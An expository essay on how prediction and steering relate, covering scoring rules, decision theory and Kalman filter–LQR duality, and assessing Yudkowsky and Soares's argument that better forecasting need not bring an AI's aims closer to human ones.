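# Prediction and Steering: How Anticipating the World and Acting on It Relate in Minds and Machines

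## What prediction and steering mean

Prediction means assigning probabilities to what one will observe. Steering means choosing actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others. A weather service mostly predicts, while a ship's pilot mostly steers but relies on predictions such as tide tables. People in several fields have claimed that prediction and steering are fundamentally interconvertible, for example that a good enough predictor is already nearly a controller, or that anything that acts well must contain a predictor. How far this is true depends on what "interconvertible" means and on a few other terms that fields use differently. The example of a room with a heater is enough to define these terms.

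### A room with a heater

A room has a thermometer and an adjustable heater. A predictor forecasts what the thermometer will read in ten minutes. A controller sets the heater so that the thermometer reads 20 degrees. We can grade the predictor by waiting ten minutes and comparing its forecast with the reading. Grading the controller also requires knowing that its target was 20 degrees.

The *state* of the room is everything about it that affects what happens next: the temperatures of the air, the walls and the outdoors, and whether a window is open. Control engineers define a state in terms of prediction, as a summary of the past that can be used to predict the future. An *observation* is what the instruments show, here the thermometer's reading, which may be off by half a degree and doesn't directly show whether the window is open. An *action* is whatever the controller can set, here the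 heater's output.

A *probability forecast* gives a probability for each possible observation, such as 20 percent for a reading of 18, 70 percent for 19, and 10 percent for 20. A *proper scoring rule* is a way of scoring these forecasts that gives forecasters the best expected score when they state the probabilities they actually believe.

*Conditioning* means updating probabilities by assuming that some event occurs. Suppose someone leaves the window open on 20 percent of days. The reading falls within ten minutes on 90 percent of the days when the window is open and 15 percent of the days when it is shut. Out of 100 days, we would expect the reading to fall on 18 days with the window open (100 × 0.2 × 0.9) and 12 days with it shut (100 × 0.8 × 0.15). So if the reading falls, the probability that the window is open rises from 20 percent to 18/30, or 60 percent.

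A *world model* is anything that gives the probability of the next state from the present state and an action. Say that in each ten minutes the room loses a tenth of the difference between inside and outside, and that the heater at full output adds two degrees. With $T$ for the temperature inside, $T_{out}$ for the temperature outside and $u$ for the heater's output between 0 and 1, the model is

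$$T_{next} = T - 0.1\,(T - T_{out}) + 2u + \text{noise}$$

The noise represents draughts and similar disturbances, so the prediction is a probability distribution around a central temperature. When it is 18 degrees inside and 8 outside, with the heat on full, the central temperature is 19 degrees.

A *policy* is a rule that maps what an agent has observed (and its goal, if the goal is an input) to an action. "Full heat below 20, otherwise off" is a policy that contains no forecast. *Utility* or *reward* is a number that measures how much someone wants an outcome. For this room, it might be minus the square of the distance from 20, so that 20 scores 0 and both 18 and 22 score −4. A tenant who pays the heating bill may prefer a utility that peaks at 17, and no fact about the room can show that her preference is wrong. *Reinforcement learning* is training that changes a policy so that it earns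 more reward. A program might start with random heater settings, receive a reward every ten minutes, and learn to repeat the settings that tend to be followed by high rewards. It can do this without anyone writing down the equation above.

The last term is *KL divergence* (for Kullback and Leibler), a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ it is

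$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

which is zero when the two agree everywhere and positive otherwise. Suppose the room is warm in half of all hours ($P$), while a forecaster gives warmth a probability of 90 percent ($Q$). With natural logarithms the divergence is about 0.51. Exchange $P$ and $Q$ and it is about 0.37, so this is not a distance in the ordinary sense. There are two ways to bring the 0.51 down to zero. The forecaster can lower her figure to 50 percent. Or somebody can install a better heater, until the room is warm in nine hours out of ten.

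### Direction of fit

Philosophers usually illustrate the difference between those two repairs with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may match word for word. Suppose the list says butter but the basket holds margarine. The mistake is in the record if the list is the detective's, and in what the man did if it is the shopper's. Frost (2012), in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, quotes the passage in full, including Anscombe's joke that the man would hardly put matters right by crossing out "butter" and writing "margarine". In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998), the detective corrects the mismatch by altering his list, and the shopper by altering the contents of his basket.

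In the heated room, a temperature logbook and the thermostat's dial correspond to the two lists. Suppose the logbook entry and the dial both read "20", but the room is at 18. The logbook entry is false and someone should correct it. The dial setting isn't false, because it is the temperature the heater is supposed to bring the room to.

Forecasts fit this description less neatly than records because they concern the future. If the forecast is 20 degrees and the reading is 18, the room has failed to match the forecast, just as it fails to match the plan of an occupant who wanted it at 20. But the forecaster responds by revising her model of the room, while the occupant turns up the heat. The same sentence, "The room will be at 20 by six," can express either a prediction or an intention. Anscombe's test, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, is whether a "Why?" that asks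 for a reason for acting applies. "Because guests are coming" gives such a reason and marks an intention, while "Because the sun is on the south wall" gives evidence and marks a prediction.

Later philosophers built a general theory of mind on Anscombe's shopping list example. *Direction of Fit* (2013) describes beliefs as having a mind-to-world direction of fit and desires as having a world-to-mind one. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, reject the theory as a way of telling the two states apart, and Frost calls the whole idea hopeless. Frost objects that the theory treats the two directions as a single relation with its terms swapped, although the way a belief aims at truth and the way a desire aims at realization differ in more than their order. Frost reads Anscombe as making the narrower point that some mistakes are in judgment and others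 in performance, and that a mistake in performance belongs to something a person does rather than to a state of mind.

The narrower point is enough to distinguish prediction from steering, since we only need to know which side counts as mistaken when the two disagree. The complaint still matters when someone proposes to derive steering from prediction simply by swapping the terms.

### The fields that study them

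Statisticians and forecasters have worked mainly on prediction. Control engineers have worked on steering, typically building devices such as thermostats, engine governors and autopilots. Decision theorists have asked what an agent with given beliefs and utilities should choose.

Cybernetics joined prediction and steering in the 1940s. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow worked on a device for aiming anti-aircraft guns. A shell takes time to arrive, so the gunner has to fire at the place where the aircraft will be. In *Cybernetics* (1948), Wiener argued that predicting this place was feasible because a pilot who turns too sharply blacks out, the aircraft responds to its control surfaces only after a delay, and a man under fire tends to fall back on his training. The path flown so far therefore carries information about the path to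 come. Wiener used the statistics of such paths to look for the best predictor, which he defined as the operation on the past path that minimizes the mean squared error of the forecast.

The device was not a success, according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, but the work led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as negative feedback, meaning action that is driven by the gap between the present state and the goal and tends to close it. He named the new field cybernetics, from the Greek word for a steersman.

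Others have since joined the two kinds of work. Predictive processing is a theory in neuroscience that the brain works by predicting its sensory input and correcting the errors. Its extension to movement is called active inference. Machine-learning researchers train models to predict and then use them to act. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who write on the dangers of advanced AI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its online supplement *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* divides all the work of intelligence into these two parts.

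### Three meanings of "interconvertible"

The weakest claim is that prediction and steering share their mathematics. In the heated room, we predict by entering the heater's output into an equation and solving for the next temperature. We steer by entering 20 degrees as the next temperature in the same equation and solving for the output. With 20 degrees inside and 8 outside, the room loses 1.2 degrees in ten minutes, so the heater must run at 60 percent to hold the temperature. This calculation needs no new information about the room, only a target. Anyone can check this kind of claim on paper. But a shared equation does not guarantee that both problems have a usable answer. At 15 degrees inside and 8 outside, we can predict the next temperature for any heater setting, but reaching 20 in ten minutes would take 285 percent of the heater's full output.

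More practically, a procedure can build one ability from the other. Given a predictor that forecasts the thermometer reading for each heater setting, the procedure can check every setting and use the one whose forecast is closest to 20 degrees. This combines a predictor, a target and a search into a controller. In the other direction, an observer with no model of the room can recover part of a world model by watching a good controller hold the room at 20. If the heater settles at 60 percent when it is 8 degrees outside and at 30 percent when it is 14, each degree of difference between inside and outside evidently takes 5 percent of the heater's output. But the observer cannot tell from these settings how quickly the room warms up, because a room that loses heat twice as fast, with a heater twice as strong, would produce the same two settings.

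A controller built from a predictor can fail even when the predictor's forecasts are correct, which makes the problem easy to miss. Suppose a predictor is trained only on past heater settings and later temperature readings from a house whose owner used full heat only on freezing nights. Full heat is followed by low readings in those records, so the predictor correctly forecasts a cold room when the heater is on full. A controller that searched over these forecasts for a way to warm the house would switch the heater off, because the forecasts reflect when the owner used full heat rather than the effect of choosing it.

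The remaining claim is that one of the two cannot be done well without the other. The evidence from simple cases is mixed. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) divided goal-directed feedback behaviour into predictive and non-predictive kinds. An amoeba just follows the source that attracts it, and they saw no evidence that it extrapolates the path of a moving source. A cat chasing a mouse runs toward where the mouse is going to be. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes two forecasts, one for the target and one for the stone. So some steering works without prediction, at least without any inside the creature or device that steers.

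Steering without prediction tends to work badly when there are delays. A radiator stays hot after its valve has closed, so a thermostat that waits for the room to reach 20 degrees before shutting off will overshoot. A good one shuts off early. Wiener observed that a badly designed thermostat can cause violent temperature swings in a house. He called the remedy anticipatory feedback and illustrated it with duck shooting, where the shooter tries to reduce the error between the gun's aim and the bird's expected position, not its present one.

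Prediction can depend on steering too. Wiener describes a driver on an icy road who makes small, quick turns of the wheel, too slight to start a skid, to feel how slippery the surface is. The driver takes these actions to better predict how the car will respond. If Anyone Builds It makes the same point about physics, where good predictions may require experiments that somebody has to plan and carry out. How far this extends is less clear. People compile accurate tide tables without influencing the moon, although they had to decide where to put the gauges.

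Even if prediction and steering depended on each other completely, that would not mean one could be converted into the other, since two different abilities can need each other. The cases that follow are therefore sorted by which of the three claims they support: shared mathematics, construction or dependence. Several support more than one claim, and in most of them the link between prediction and steering fails at some point.

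## The argument for splitting intelligence into prediction and steering

Yudkowsky and Soares split intelligence into prediction and steering to argue that an AI can become steadily better at forecasting the world without its aims coming any closer to the ones people would choose for it. In *If Anyone Builds It*, they start by comparing intelligence to engines. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles have very little in common inside, but we call them all engines because they turn some other form of energy into motion. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise define intelligence by the work it does, which is predicting and steering. The stock market does some predicting when share prices anticipate company earnings, and the chess program Stockfish does some steering when it forces checkmate on a human opponent.

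They separate prediction from steering because we can score a forecast from the outcome alone, but to score steering we also need to know the target, as with the heated room. All forecasts are checked against the same world, so two minds that start from the same information and keep improving will make increasingly similar forecasts. For example, almost any model that learns to predict the view from a webcam pointed at the sky will give high probability to blue, grey or black.

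Nothing similar makes aims converge. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that some steering skills are useful for any destination, as driving skills are, but nothing else in the problem settles the destination itself. More data and computing power may correct a mistaken forecast automatically, but they do not do the same for an aim that people dislike.

They cite the utility theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern as formal support. As they roughly summarize it, anything that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes resources or behaves as though it had probabilities and a utility function. They illustrate the waste with Aesop's fox, who jumps for some grapes, cannot reach them, and decides that they were probably sour. His failure to reach the grapes was no evidence about their taste, so he let a failure of steering change a prediction. Suppose a rabbit who can reach the grapes then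 offers them to him for next to nothing, and he refuses. If he wanted grapes, he should have bought them, and if he didn't, he should not have spent energy jumping. In either case, he would have done better to judge the grapes separately from his ability to get them.

The argument requires that forecasts can be scored objectively and that a competent agent's behaviour can be divided into beliefs and aims. The mathematics supports both claims, but less strongly than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest.

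### Scoring a forecast

Not every plausible way of marking forecasts rewards honesty. Suppose the chance of a blue sky is 0.8, and a forecaster's mark is whatever probability he gave to the outcome that occurs. If he says 0.8, he earns 0.8 on eight days in ten and 0.2 on the other two, for an average of 0.68. If he claims to be certain of blue, he earns 1 on eight days and nothing on two, for an average of 0.80. (If Anyone Builds It prints 0.64 for the honest forecaster, which leaves out the 0.04 he earns from the other days.) Lecture slides from the University of Pennsylvania give the general formula. Someone who believes $q$ and states $p$ expects to earn

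$$qp + (1-q)(1-p)$$

which is a straight line in $p$, so the best statement lies at one end. Whenever $q$ is above one half, the forecaster should claim certainty.

People often confuse the best forecast with the best action. Yudkowsky's *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* describes a 1966 experiment in which Tversky and Edwards showed people a random sequence of cards, 70 percent blue and 30 percent red, and asked them to guess each one. Even with a nickel for each correct guess, people said "blue" only about 76 percent of the time. The best forecast for each card was a 70 percent chance of blue, but the best strategy was to guess blue every time, as if certain. That would have been right on 70 percent of the cards, while guessing blue on a random 70 percent of them would be right only 58 percent of the time.

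The logarithmic score repairs the marking scheme. The forecaster's mark is now the logarithm of the probability he gave to the outcome that occurred. These marks are negative, and closer to zero is better. With a true chance of 0.8, honesty earns on average

$$0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 \approx -0.50$$

while claiming 0.99 earns −0.93, because the occasional grey day costs so much. Understating his confidence at 0.7 earns −0.53. A forecaster who claims certainty risks a mark of minus infinity.

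Squared error also rewards honesty, so that requirement alone does not single out the logarithm. Yudkowsky adds a second requirement, that the total score should not depend on how the examiner groups the questions. Suppose Ann gives 90 percent to a blue sky and 90 percent to dry ground, while Ben gives 85 percent and 99 percent. Both treat sky and ground as independent, and the day turns out blue and dry. If the examiner asks two separate questions, the squared errors add up to 0.020 for Ann and 0.023 for Ben, so Ann wins. If the examiner instead asks one question with four possible answers (blue and dry, blue and wet, and so on), the errors are 0.026 for Ann and 0.024 for Ben, so Ben wins even though neither of them has changed an opinion.

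Logarithms remove the problem because the probability of two things together is a product, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Ben's probability for blue and dry is 0.85 × 0.99, so his score is log 0.85 + log 0.99. He scores −0.17 and Ann scores −0.21 under either grouping. Apart from the choice of base, only the logarithm has this property.

There is another route to the same rule. McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, starts from the requirement that a forecaster's mark depend only on the probability she gave to what actually happened. Call this mark $f(p)$, and suppose there are three or more possible outcomes. If the rule rewards honesty, an honest forecaster must gain nothing on average by shifting a sliver of probability from one outcome to another. That requires

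$$p_1 f'(p_1) = p_2 f'(p_2)$$

for any two outcomes, whatever their probabilities. So $x f'(x)$ must be constant, which makes $f$ a multiple of the logarithm. Shuford, Albert and Massengill proved this in 1966 for smooth scoring functions, and McCutcheon shows that the smoothness is unnecessary.

McCutcheon defends the requirement with an example. Somebody tosses a coin and rolls a die only if the coin lands tails. Two forecasters both give heads a 70 percent chance, but the first thinks the die has a one-third chance of landing six and the second thinks one half. The coin lands heads. Under squared error, the first forecaster scores worse because of her opinion about a die that nobody rolled, which seems unfair.

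The economist Reinhard Selten still preferred squared error. McCutcheon reports his objection that the logarithmic score makes giving zero to something that then happens "an unforgivable sin". A forecaster's score can also depend on whether she said one in a hundred thousand or one in ten billion, when she will seldom have good grounds for choosing between them. McCutcheon replies that a forecaster who gives zero to a real possibility would lose unlimited bets on it, and that one who gives an outcome a one-in-a-trillion chance loses only about 40 bits if it happens. Selten also wanted symmetry, meaning that the penalty for stating $r$ when the truth is $p$ should equal the penalty for stating $p$ when the truth is $r$. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, explains that only squared error has this property. Under the logarithmic score,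 the penalty is the KL divergence, which can change when $r$ and $p$ are swapped. Only the logarithm satisfies the demand that grouping not matter, so the choice between the two rules depends on which demand one accepts. The case for the grouping demand looks better to me than the case for symmetry, but it is a case about what to want from a score.

### Where good rules disagree

Every proper scoring rule gives the best expected score to a forecaster who states the true probabilities. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, and that this is unavoidable. Suppose a bold forecaster gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 on nine yes/no questions and 0.001 on a tenth, while a cautious one gives it 0.65 every time. The bold forecaster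 does better on total squared error, where lower is better, with 1.02 against 1.23. The cautious one does much better on total log score, where higher is better, with −4.31 against −7.37, because the one bad miss lowers the bold forecaster's score by 6.91.

The same thing can happen on a single question with three answers. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, imagines a football match between Brazil and Ghana. One forecaster gives a Brazilian win, a draw and a loss probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, and another gives 55, 45 and 0. Brazil wins. The first forecaster does better on squared error, because she spread the rest of her probability more evenly, but the second does better on the log score, having given the win 55 percent.

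In practice, different scoring rules often rank forecasters similarly. Bickel compared the rules on five years of exams at Stanford, in which 1,030 students assigned probabilities to the four possible answers to each question. The rank correlation between total marks under squared error and under the logarithmic rule was 0.991, where 1 means identical rankings. In an older experiment with 72 people forecasting share prices, the correlation was lower, ranging from 0.768 to 0.938 depending on the session.

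Goals also affect how predictions are scored, through the choice of scoring rule. Suppose a fruit grower can cover her trees for 1 unit of money, and loses 10 units if frost strikes them uncovered. She should cover them whenever the chance of frost is above 10 percent. If she charges her forecaster whatever she spends or loses, he can do no better than report his honest estimate, so the rule is proper. But it gives the same score to forecasts of 20 and 90 percent, since she covers the trees in both cases. The tutorial by Wang and Yu (2026), *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets*, treats a proper scoring rule and a decision problem as equivalent, and *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions* (2025) cites work by Johnstone and colleagues that builds scoring rules directly from a decision maker's utility function. Even the logarithmic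 rule corresponds to a decision problem, since MacKay shows that it measures how fast a gambler's bankroll grows if he bets the best fraction of it each time.

*If Anyone Builds It* therefore goes too far in claiming that there is roughly "only one really good way" to evaluate a forecaster. The argument about convergence needs only that the true probabilities get the best expected score, which they do under every strictly proper rule. A more serious limit is that a score covers only forecasts that somebody checks. Two predictors can agree on every thermometer reading so far but disagree about heater settings that nobody has tried, and no scoring rule will resolve that disagreement until somebody tries one of those settings.

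A scoring rule also elicits honest forecasts only from a forecaster who wants a high expected score. MacKay describes the end of a prediction tournament with a single prize. A player in second place who believes an outcome is 55 percent likely may state 100 percent, because only a lucky gamble can put her in front. The leader has the opposite incentive. When MacKay was leading with a few games to go, he switched to cautious forecasts close to the bookmakers' odds. Risk aversion distorts forecasts too. Bickel cites a calculation in which one kind of risk-averse forecaster, scored by squared error, does best to state about 64 percent when she believes 90 percent. Getting honest predictions from a scoring rule therefore depends on what the forecaster is already steering toward.

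### Two sets of beliefs behind the same choices

The theorem that Yudkowsky and Soares cite takes probabilities as given, so it does not derive an agent's beliefs from its preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered an agent choosing among lotteries with given chances, such as a 30 percent chance of a holiday. If the agent's preferences meet a few consistency conditions, there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. To find this function, an experimenter gives the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst 0. The experimenter then offers to exchange a middling outcome for a lottery between the best and the worst. The lowest chance of the best outcome that the agent would accept is the middling outcome's utility.

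In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage derived an agent's beliefs and utilities together from its choices among acts whose results depend on the state of the world. Someone who would rather win £10 if it rains than £10 if it stays dry presumably thinks rain is more likely. With enough comparisons like this, one can work out numerical probabilities. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* gives the result that the agent ranks each act $f$ by the average of $u(f(s))$ over the states $s$, that the utility function $u$ is unique apart from its zero point and unit, and that the probabilities are unique given $u$. In the opening section's terms, this is a construction that recovers predictions from steering.

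The construction assumes that £10 is worth the same to the man whether or not it rains. Suppose Carla gives a recession an even chance, and a pound would be worth twice as much to her in one. Dev gives a recession a probability of 2/3, and a pound is worth the same to him in any case. Someone offers each of them a deal that pays $x$ pounds in a recession and $y$ pounds otherwise. They value it at

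$$\text{Carla: } \tfrac12(2x) + \tfrac12 y = x + \tfrac12 y \qquad \text{Dev: } \tfrac23 x + \tfrac13 y = \tfrac23\left(x + \tfrac12 y\right)$$

Dev's figure is always two thirds of Carla's, so they rank every possible deal in the same order. No record of their choices among such deals can show which of them expects the recession.

Asking them for a forecast would not help if the reward were money. If Carla is paid in pounds by the log score, she does best to report a 2/3 chance of recession, because she cares twice as much about her payment in a recession. She would give the same answer under squared error. The scoring rules described earlier measure belief only when the observer already knows how much the score matters to the forecaster in each state.

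Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *State-Dependent Utilities*, trace the difficulty to deciding which outcomes count as constant, since different decisions can yield different "unique" probabilities. Suppose a pound buys two dollars in a recession and one dollar otherwise. An economist who watches Dev and treats a pound as the constant prize will infer that he gives a recession a probability of 2/3, while one who treats a dollar as the constant prize will infer 1/2 from the same choices. Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, let utility vary with events and obtain probabilities that are not unique, then look for economic grounds to select one set. According to *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, the uniqueness of Savage's probabilities rests on a convention that has no meaning in terms of choice, so choices cannot refute it.

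The philosopher Richard Jeffrey built a decision theory in which the ambiguity goes deeper. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), an agent ranks propositions by how welcome it would be for them to be true. The desirability of a proposition is the average utility of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities given that it is true. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the theorem that recovers probabilities and desirabilities from such a ranking, and in general it does not recover a single pair. Here are two people thinking about tomorrow's weather:

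| | Sun | Cloud | Storm | Sun or cloud | Cloud or storm | Sun or storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person's probability | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| First person's desirability | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |
| Second person's probability | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Second person's desirability | 2/3 | 0 | −2 | 2/5 | −2/3 | 0 |

Two agents can both rank sun first, then "sun or cloud", and so on down to storm, with the same ties, yet assign different probabilities. The first thinks sun and storm are equally likely, while the second thinks sun is three times as likely as storm and dreads storms more. In Jeffrey's theory, the probabilities are unique only if desirability has no upper or lower limit, which is a strong assumption.

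### Whether a desire could be a belief

Several splits can fit the same agent, but some philosophers would object to any split between prediction and steering, because they think that to desire something is to believe it would be good. If they are right, aims are a kind of prediction, or at least judgments with correct answers, and better minds might converge on the same aims.

David Lewis argued in *Desire as Belief* (1988) that decision theory rules out the simple form of this view. Let $H$ be "I help" and $G$ be "helping would be good", and suppose that goodness is all or nothing. On this view, the strength of a person's desire to help equals her probability for $G$. In Jeffrey's theory, she judges the desirability of $H$ on the assumption that $H$ is true, so learning $H$ doesn't change its desirability. If the view is right, learning $H$ must also leave her probability for $G$ unchanged,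 and this must hold whatever else she learns.

It doesn't hold. Suppose she starts by treating $H$ and $G$ as independent, each with probability 1/2, so each of the four combinations has probability 1/4. She then learns only that at least one of $H$ and $G$ is true. Three equally likely combinations remain, and $G$ is true in two of them, so her probability for $G$ is 2/3. She helps in two of the three, and $G$ is true in one of those two, so if she then learned $H$, her probability for $G$ would fall to 1/2. Her desire to help cannot equal both 2/3 and 1/2.

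Huw Price replied that the desire should match the probability of $G$ given $H$, which is 1/2 both before and after she learns that at least one of $G$ and $H$ is true. This version avoids the contradiction, so Lewis's proof does not settle whether facts about value can make aims right or wrong. Even if they can, the AI argument can still hold, because a machine might accurately predict what is good, or what people call good, and steer toward something else.

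### Inferring aims from behaviour

Carla and Dev choose consistently. When an agent makes mistakes, an observer has to infer its aims and its mistakes together, and Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that behaviour alone is not enough to do this. They describe an agent as a reward function combined with a planner, the process that turns the reward into actions. Many different combinations yield the same actions. The agent could be perfectly maximising a reward for doing exactly what it does. It could also be perfectly minimising the opposite reward, or it could have no aims and a planner that produces these actions regardless.

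Armstrong and Mindermann prove that preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out these contrived combinations. Any correct account of the agent's aims and biases contains enough information to generate its behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest program that does so. A contrived combination consists of that program and a few fixed lines, so it is about as simple as a correct account can be. The observer therefore needs assumptions that observation cannot supply, for instance that people who express regret have usually made a mistake.

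The fox example has the same problem. If Anyone Builds It calls him inefficient because no "simple, time-independent" utility function fits what he does. Without that restriction, one can say that he likes jumping, or that he stopped wanting the grapes when he landed, and on either reading he has wasted nothing. Most people would find those readings silly because of what they know about foxes and about the human habit Aesop was mocking.

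An observer can narrow the possibilities by assuming that the agent predicts well. If recessions have come in half of all comparable periods and Carla has studied the record, she probably gives the next one about an even chance, and her choices then imply that she values money twice as much in a recession. Because good predictors' forecasts converge, the observer can use their own best forecast in place of the agent's. The method works best for very competent agents and events with a long record. It doesn't help with the fox, whose forecasts are what is in doubt, and it doesn't rule out that an agent simply wants to do whatever it does.

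Defenders of the split can also deny that choices are the only evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgment that explains choices, not a disposition to choose. *Realism and representations in decision theory* likewise holds that two representations can determine the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent. On this view, there is a fact about whether Carla expects a recession, even if her trades don't reveal it. One might learn it by talking to her or, with a machine, by examining its internal workings.

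Yudkowsky and Soares reply more modestly that prediction and steering are kinds of work, and that the same machinery may do both. A mind needn't have a separate module for each, just as a motor and a hamster can do the same work without sharing parts. This answers the objection that nobody can find the two parts inside a brain or a neural network. It doesn't solve the problem of the destination, because nobody can say how much steering a system has done without first saying where it was going. For Stockfish, the rules of chess and the programmers' intentions settle that. When a system gets its aims from training, there may be nothing comparable to consult.

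Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* also objects to the book's definition, arguing that it assumes the book's conclusion because an intelligence that steers by definition is a "world-shaping agent" by definition. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can forecast a journey without driving the car. The review describes language models as prediction without steering, and argues that when companies turn them into agents, the parts that set goals and plan are ordinary engineering that people can inspect.

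The objection is correct that a definition cannot show that any particular predictor will steer. But it misdescribes the supplement, which separates prediction from steering and allows readers to define intelligence differently. The book's argument depends on the factual claim that developers will build systems that do both. The review's account, in which planning is built by hand around a passive predictor, is also a factual claim, and it has become harder to defend as developers train language models directly on completing tasks.

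## Estimating and controlling a linear system with a noisy sensor

For linear-quadratic-Gaussian control problems, engineers can design a predictor and a controller separately, connect them, and prove that no other design would do better. Linear means that the next state and the sensor reading are weighted sums of the present state, the action and some noise. Quadratic means that penalties grow with the square of the error and of the effort, and Gaussian means that the noise follows a bell curve.

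Suppose a boat has to stay above a wreck while divers work. Let $x$ be its distance east of the wreck in metres. Once a minute an autopilot runs the engine to move the boat by $u$ metres, and the current then shifts it by a random amount $v$ with variance 1. A position sensor gives a reading $y$, which is off by an error $w$ with variance 2:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + v_t, \qquad y_t = x_t + w_t$$

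The penalty for each minute is $x^2 + 2u^2$, so being 2 metres off adds 4, and moving the boat by 2 metres adds 8. The autopilot's objective is to minimise the average penalty. To do this, it has to estimate where the boat is from unreliable readings and decide how hard to push.

### Predict, compare, correct

The *Kalman filter*, named after the engineer Rudolf Kalman, solves the first problem. It keeps an estimate of the state and a variance that measures how far off the estimate is likely to be. Suppose the estimate is 3 metres east with a variance of 1, and the autopilot moves the boat 1.5 metres west. The filter predicts a position of 1.5 metres east and raises the variance to 2, because the current adds a variance of 1. Then the sensor reads 2.5 metres, which is 1 metre more than predicted. The sensor's error also has a variance of 2, so the filter moves its estimate halfway to the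 reading, to 2.0 metres. Averaging two equally unreliable figures with independent errors halves the variance, back to 1.

In general, if the predicted position has variance $V$, the filter corrects its prediction by a fraction $V/(2+V)$ of the gap between reading and prediction. This fraction is the correction gain. The variance of the next minute's prediction is

$$V_{next} = 1 + V - \frac{V^2}{2+V}$$

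where the 1 comes from the current and the last term is the uncertainty that the reading removes. When $V$ is 2, the equation gives 2 again, and the gain stays at 1/2.

The variance equation contains none of the readings, so an engineer can calculate every gain before the boat leaves harbour. Kalman and Bucy made this equation the centre of the theory in *New Results in Linear Filtering and Prediction Theory* (1961). Earlier designers, following Wiener, had solved an integral equation for the best weights on past data, and usually assumed that the signal had a finite variance. A boat with its engine off breaks that assumption because it can drift any distance from the wreck, but the Kalman filter can still track it.

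### Working back from the end

To decide how hard to push, assume for now that the autopilot sees $x$ exactly. The solution to this simpler problem is the *linear-quadratic regulator*. Suppose only one move remains, and the boat's final position will cost the square of its distance from the wreck. The autopilot must minimize

$$2u^2 + (x+u)^2$$

Moving all the way back would incur a penalty of $2x^2$, and staying put would incur $x^2$. The best choice is to move a third of the way back, for a penalty of $\tfrac23x^2$. Adding $x^2$ for the present minute gives about $1.67x^2$ as the total penalty for being $x$ metres off with one move left.

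That total tells the autopilot what each position is worth when two moves remain, and it can repeat the calculation as far back as it likes. If being $x$ metres off next minute will cost $Px^2$ from then on, the best action now is to move back a fraction $P/(2+P)$ of the distance, and the coefficient for the present minute is

$$P_{now} = 1 + P - \frac{P^2}{2+P}$$

$P$ is 1 at the end of the job and, going back a minute at a time, rises to 1.67, 1.91 and 1.98 before settling at 2. Over the same steps, the feedback gain rises from 1/3 to 0.45 and 0.49 and settles at 1/2. So for most of the job the autopilot moves the boat halfway back each minute, and it pushes less near the end because there is less time to benefit. The random current adds 2 to the average cost per minute but doesn't change the best gain.

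### Kalman's duality

The equations for $V$ and $P$ are the same. Kalman showed in 1960 that this happens in general: the solution of any linear estimation problem is also the solution of a control problem with certain quantities swapped. Doya (2021), in *Canonical Cortical Circuits and the Duality of Bayesian Inference and Optimal Control*, lists the pairs:

| Estimation | Control |
|---|---|
| Variance of the estimate | Cost coefficient of the state |
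| Variance of the random drift | Cost of error |
| Variance of the sensor's error | Cost of effort |
| How the state affects the readings | How actions affect the state |
| Correction gain | Feedback gain |
| Calculation runs forward from the start | Calculation runs backward from the end |

If the state has several components, the swap also reverses which components influence which. For example, if position depends on velocity in one problem, velocity depends on position in the other.

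One can see why the swap works, and why time runs backwards, by writing the estimate as a weighted sum of past readings. *Arrow of Time in Estimation and Control* (2024) calls this the minimum variance form of the duality. Switch the boat's engine off and try to predict its next position. Begin with a weight of 1 on that position, and go back one minute at a time. Each step back brings in that minute's drift, multiplied by the weight $z$ still left over. Putting a weight $h$ on that minute's reading reduces the leftover weight to $z-h$ but brings in the sensor's error, multiplied by $h$. Apart from a term for the uncertainty about where the boat started, the variance of the whole prediction is therefore

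$$\sum \left(1\cdot z^2 + 2\cdot h^2\right)$$

This is the boat's running cost, with the leftover weight in place of distance and the weight on each reading in place of effort. Choosing the weights amounts to steering $z$ from 1 to 0 backward in time. After a long run of readings, the best weights are 1/2 on the latest, 1/4 on the one before, then 1/8 and so on. If the boat starts a metre off and there is no current, the autopilot's best moves are also 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a metre and so on, but forward in time.

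*Least-Squares State Estimation, LQR and LQ-Tracking* (2026) argues that the filter and the regulator are not a convincing pair, because the filter has to keep an estimate from one moment to the next while the regulator needs no memory. It finds a closer match between the filter and a controller that follows a changing target. The objection fairly describes the two devices, but Kalman's result is about the equations that determine their gains.

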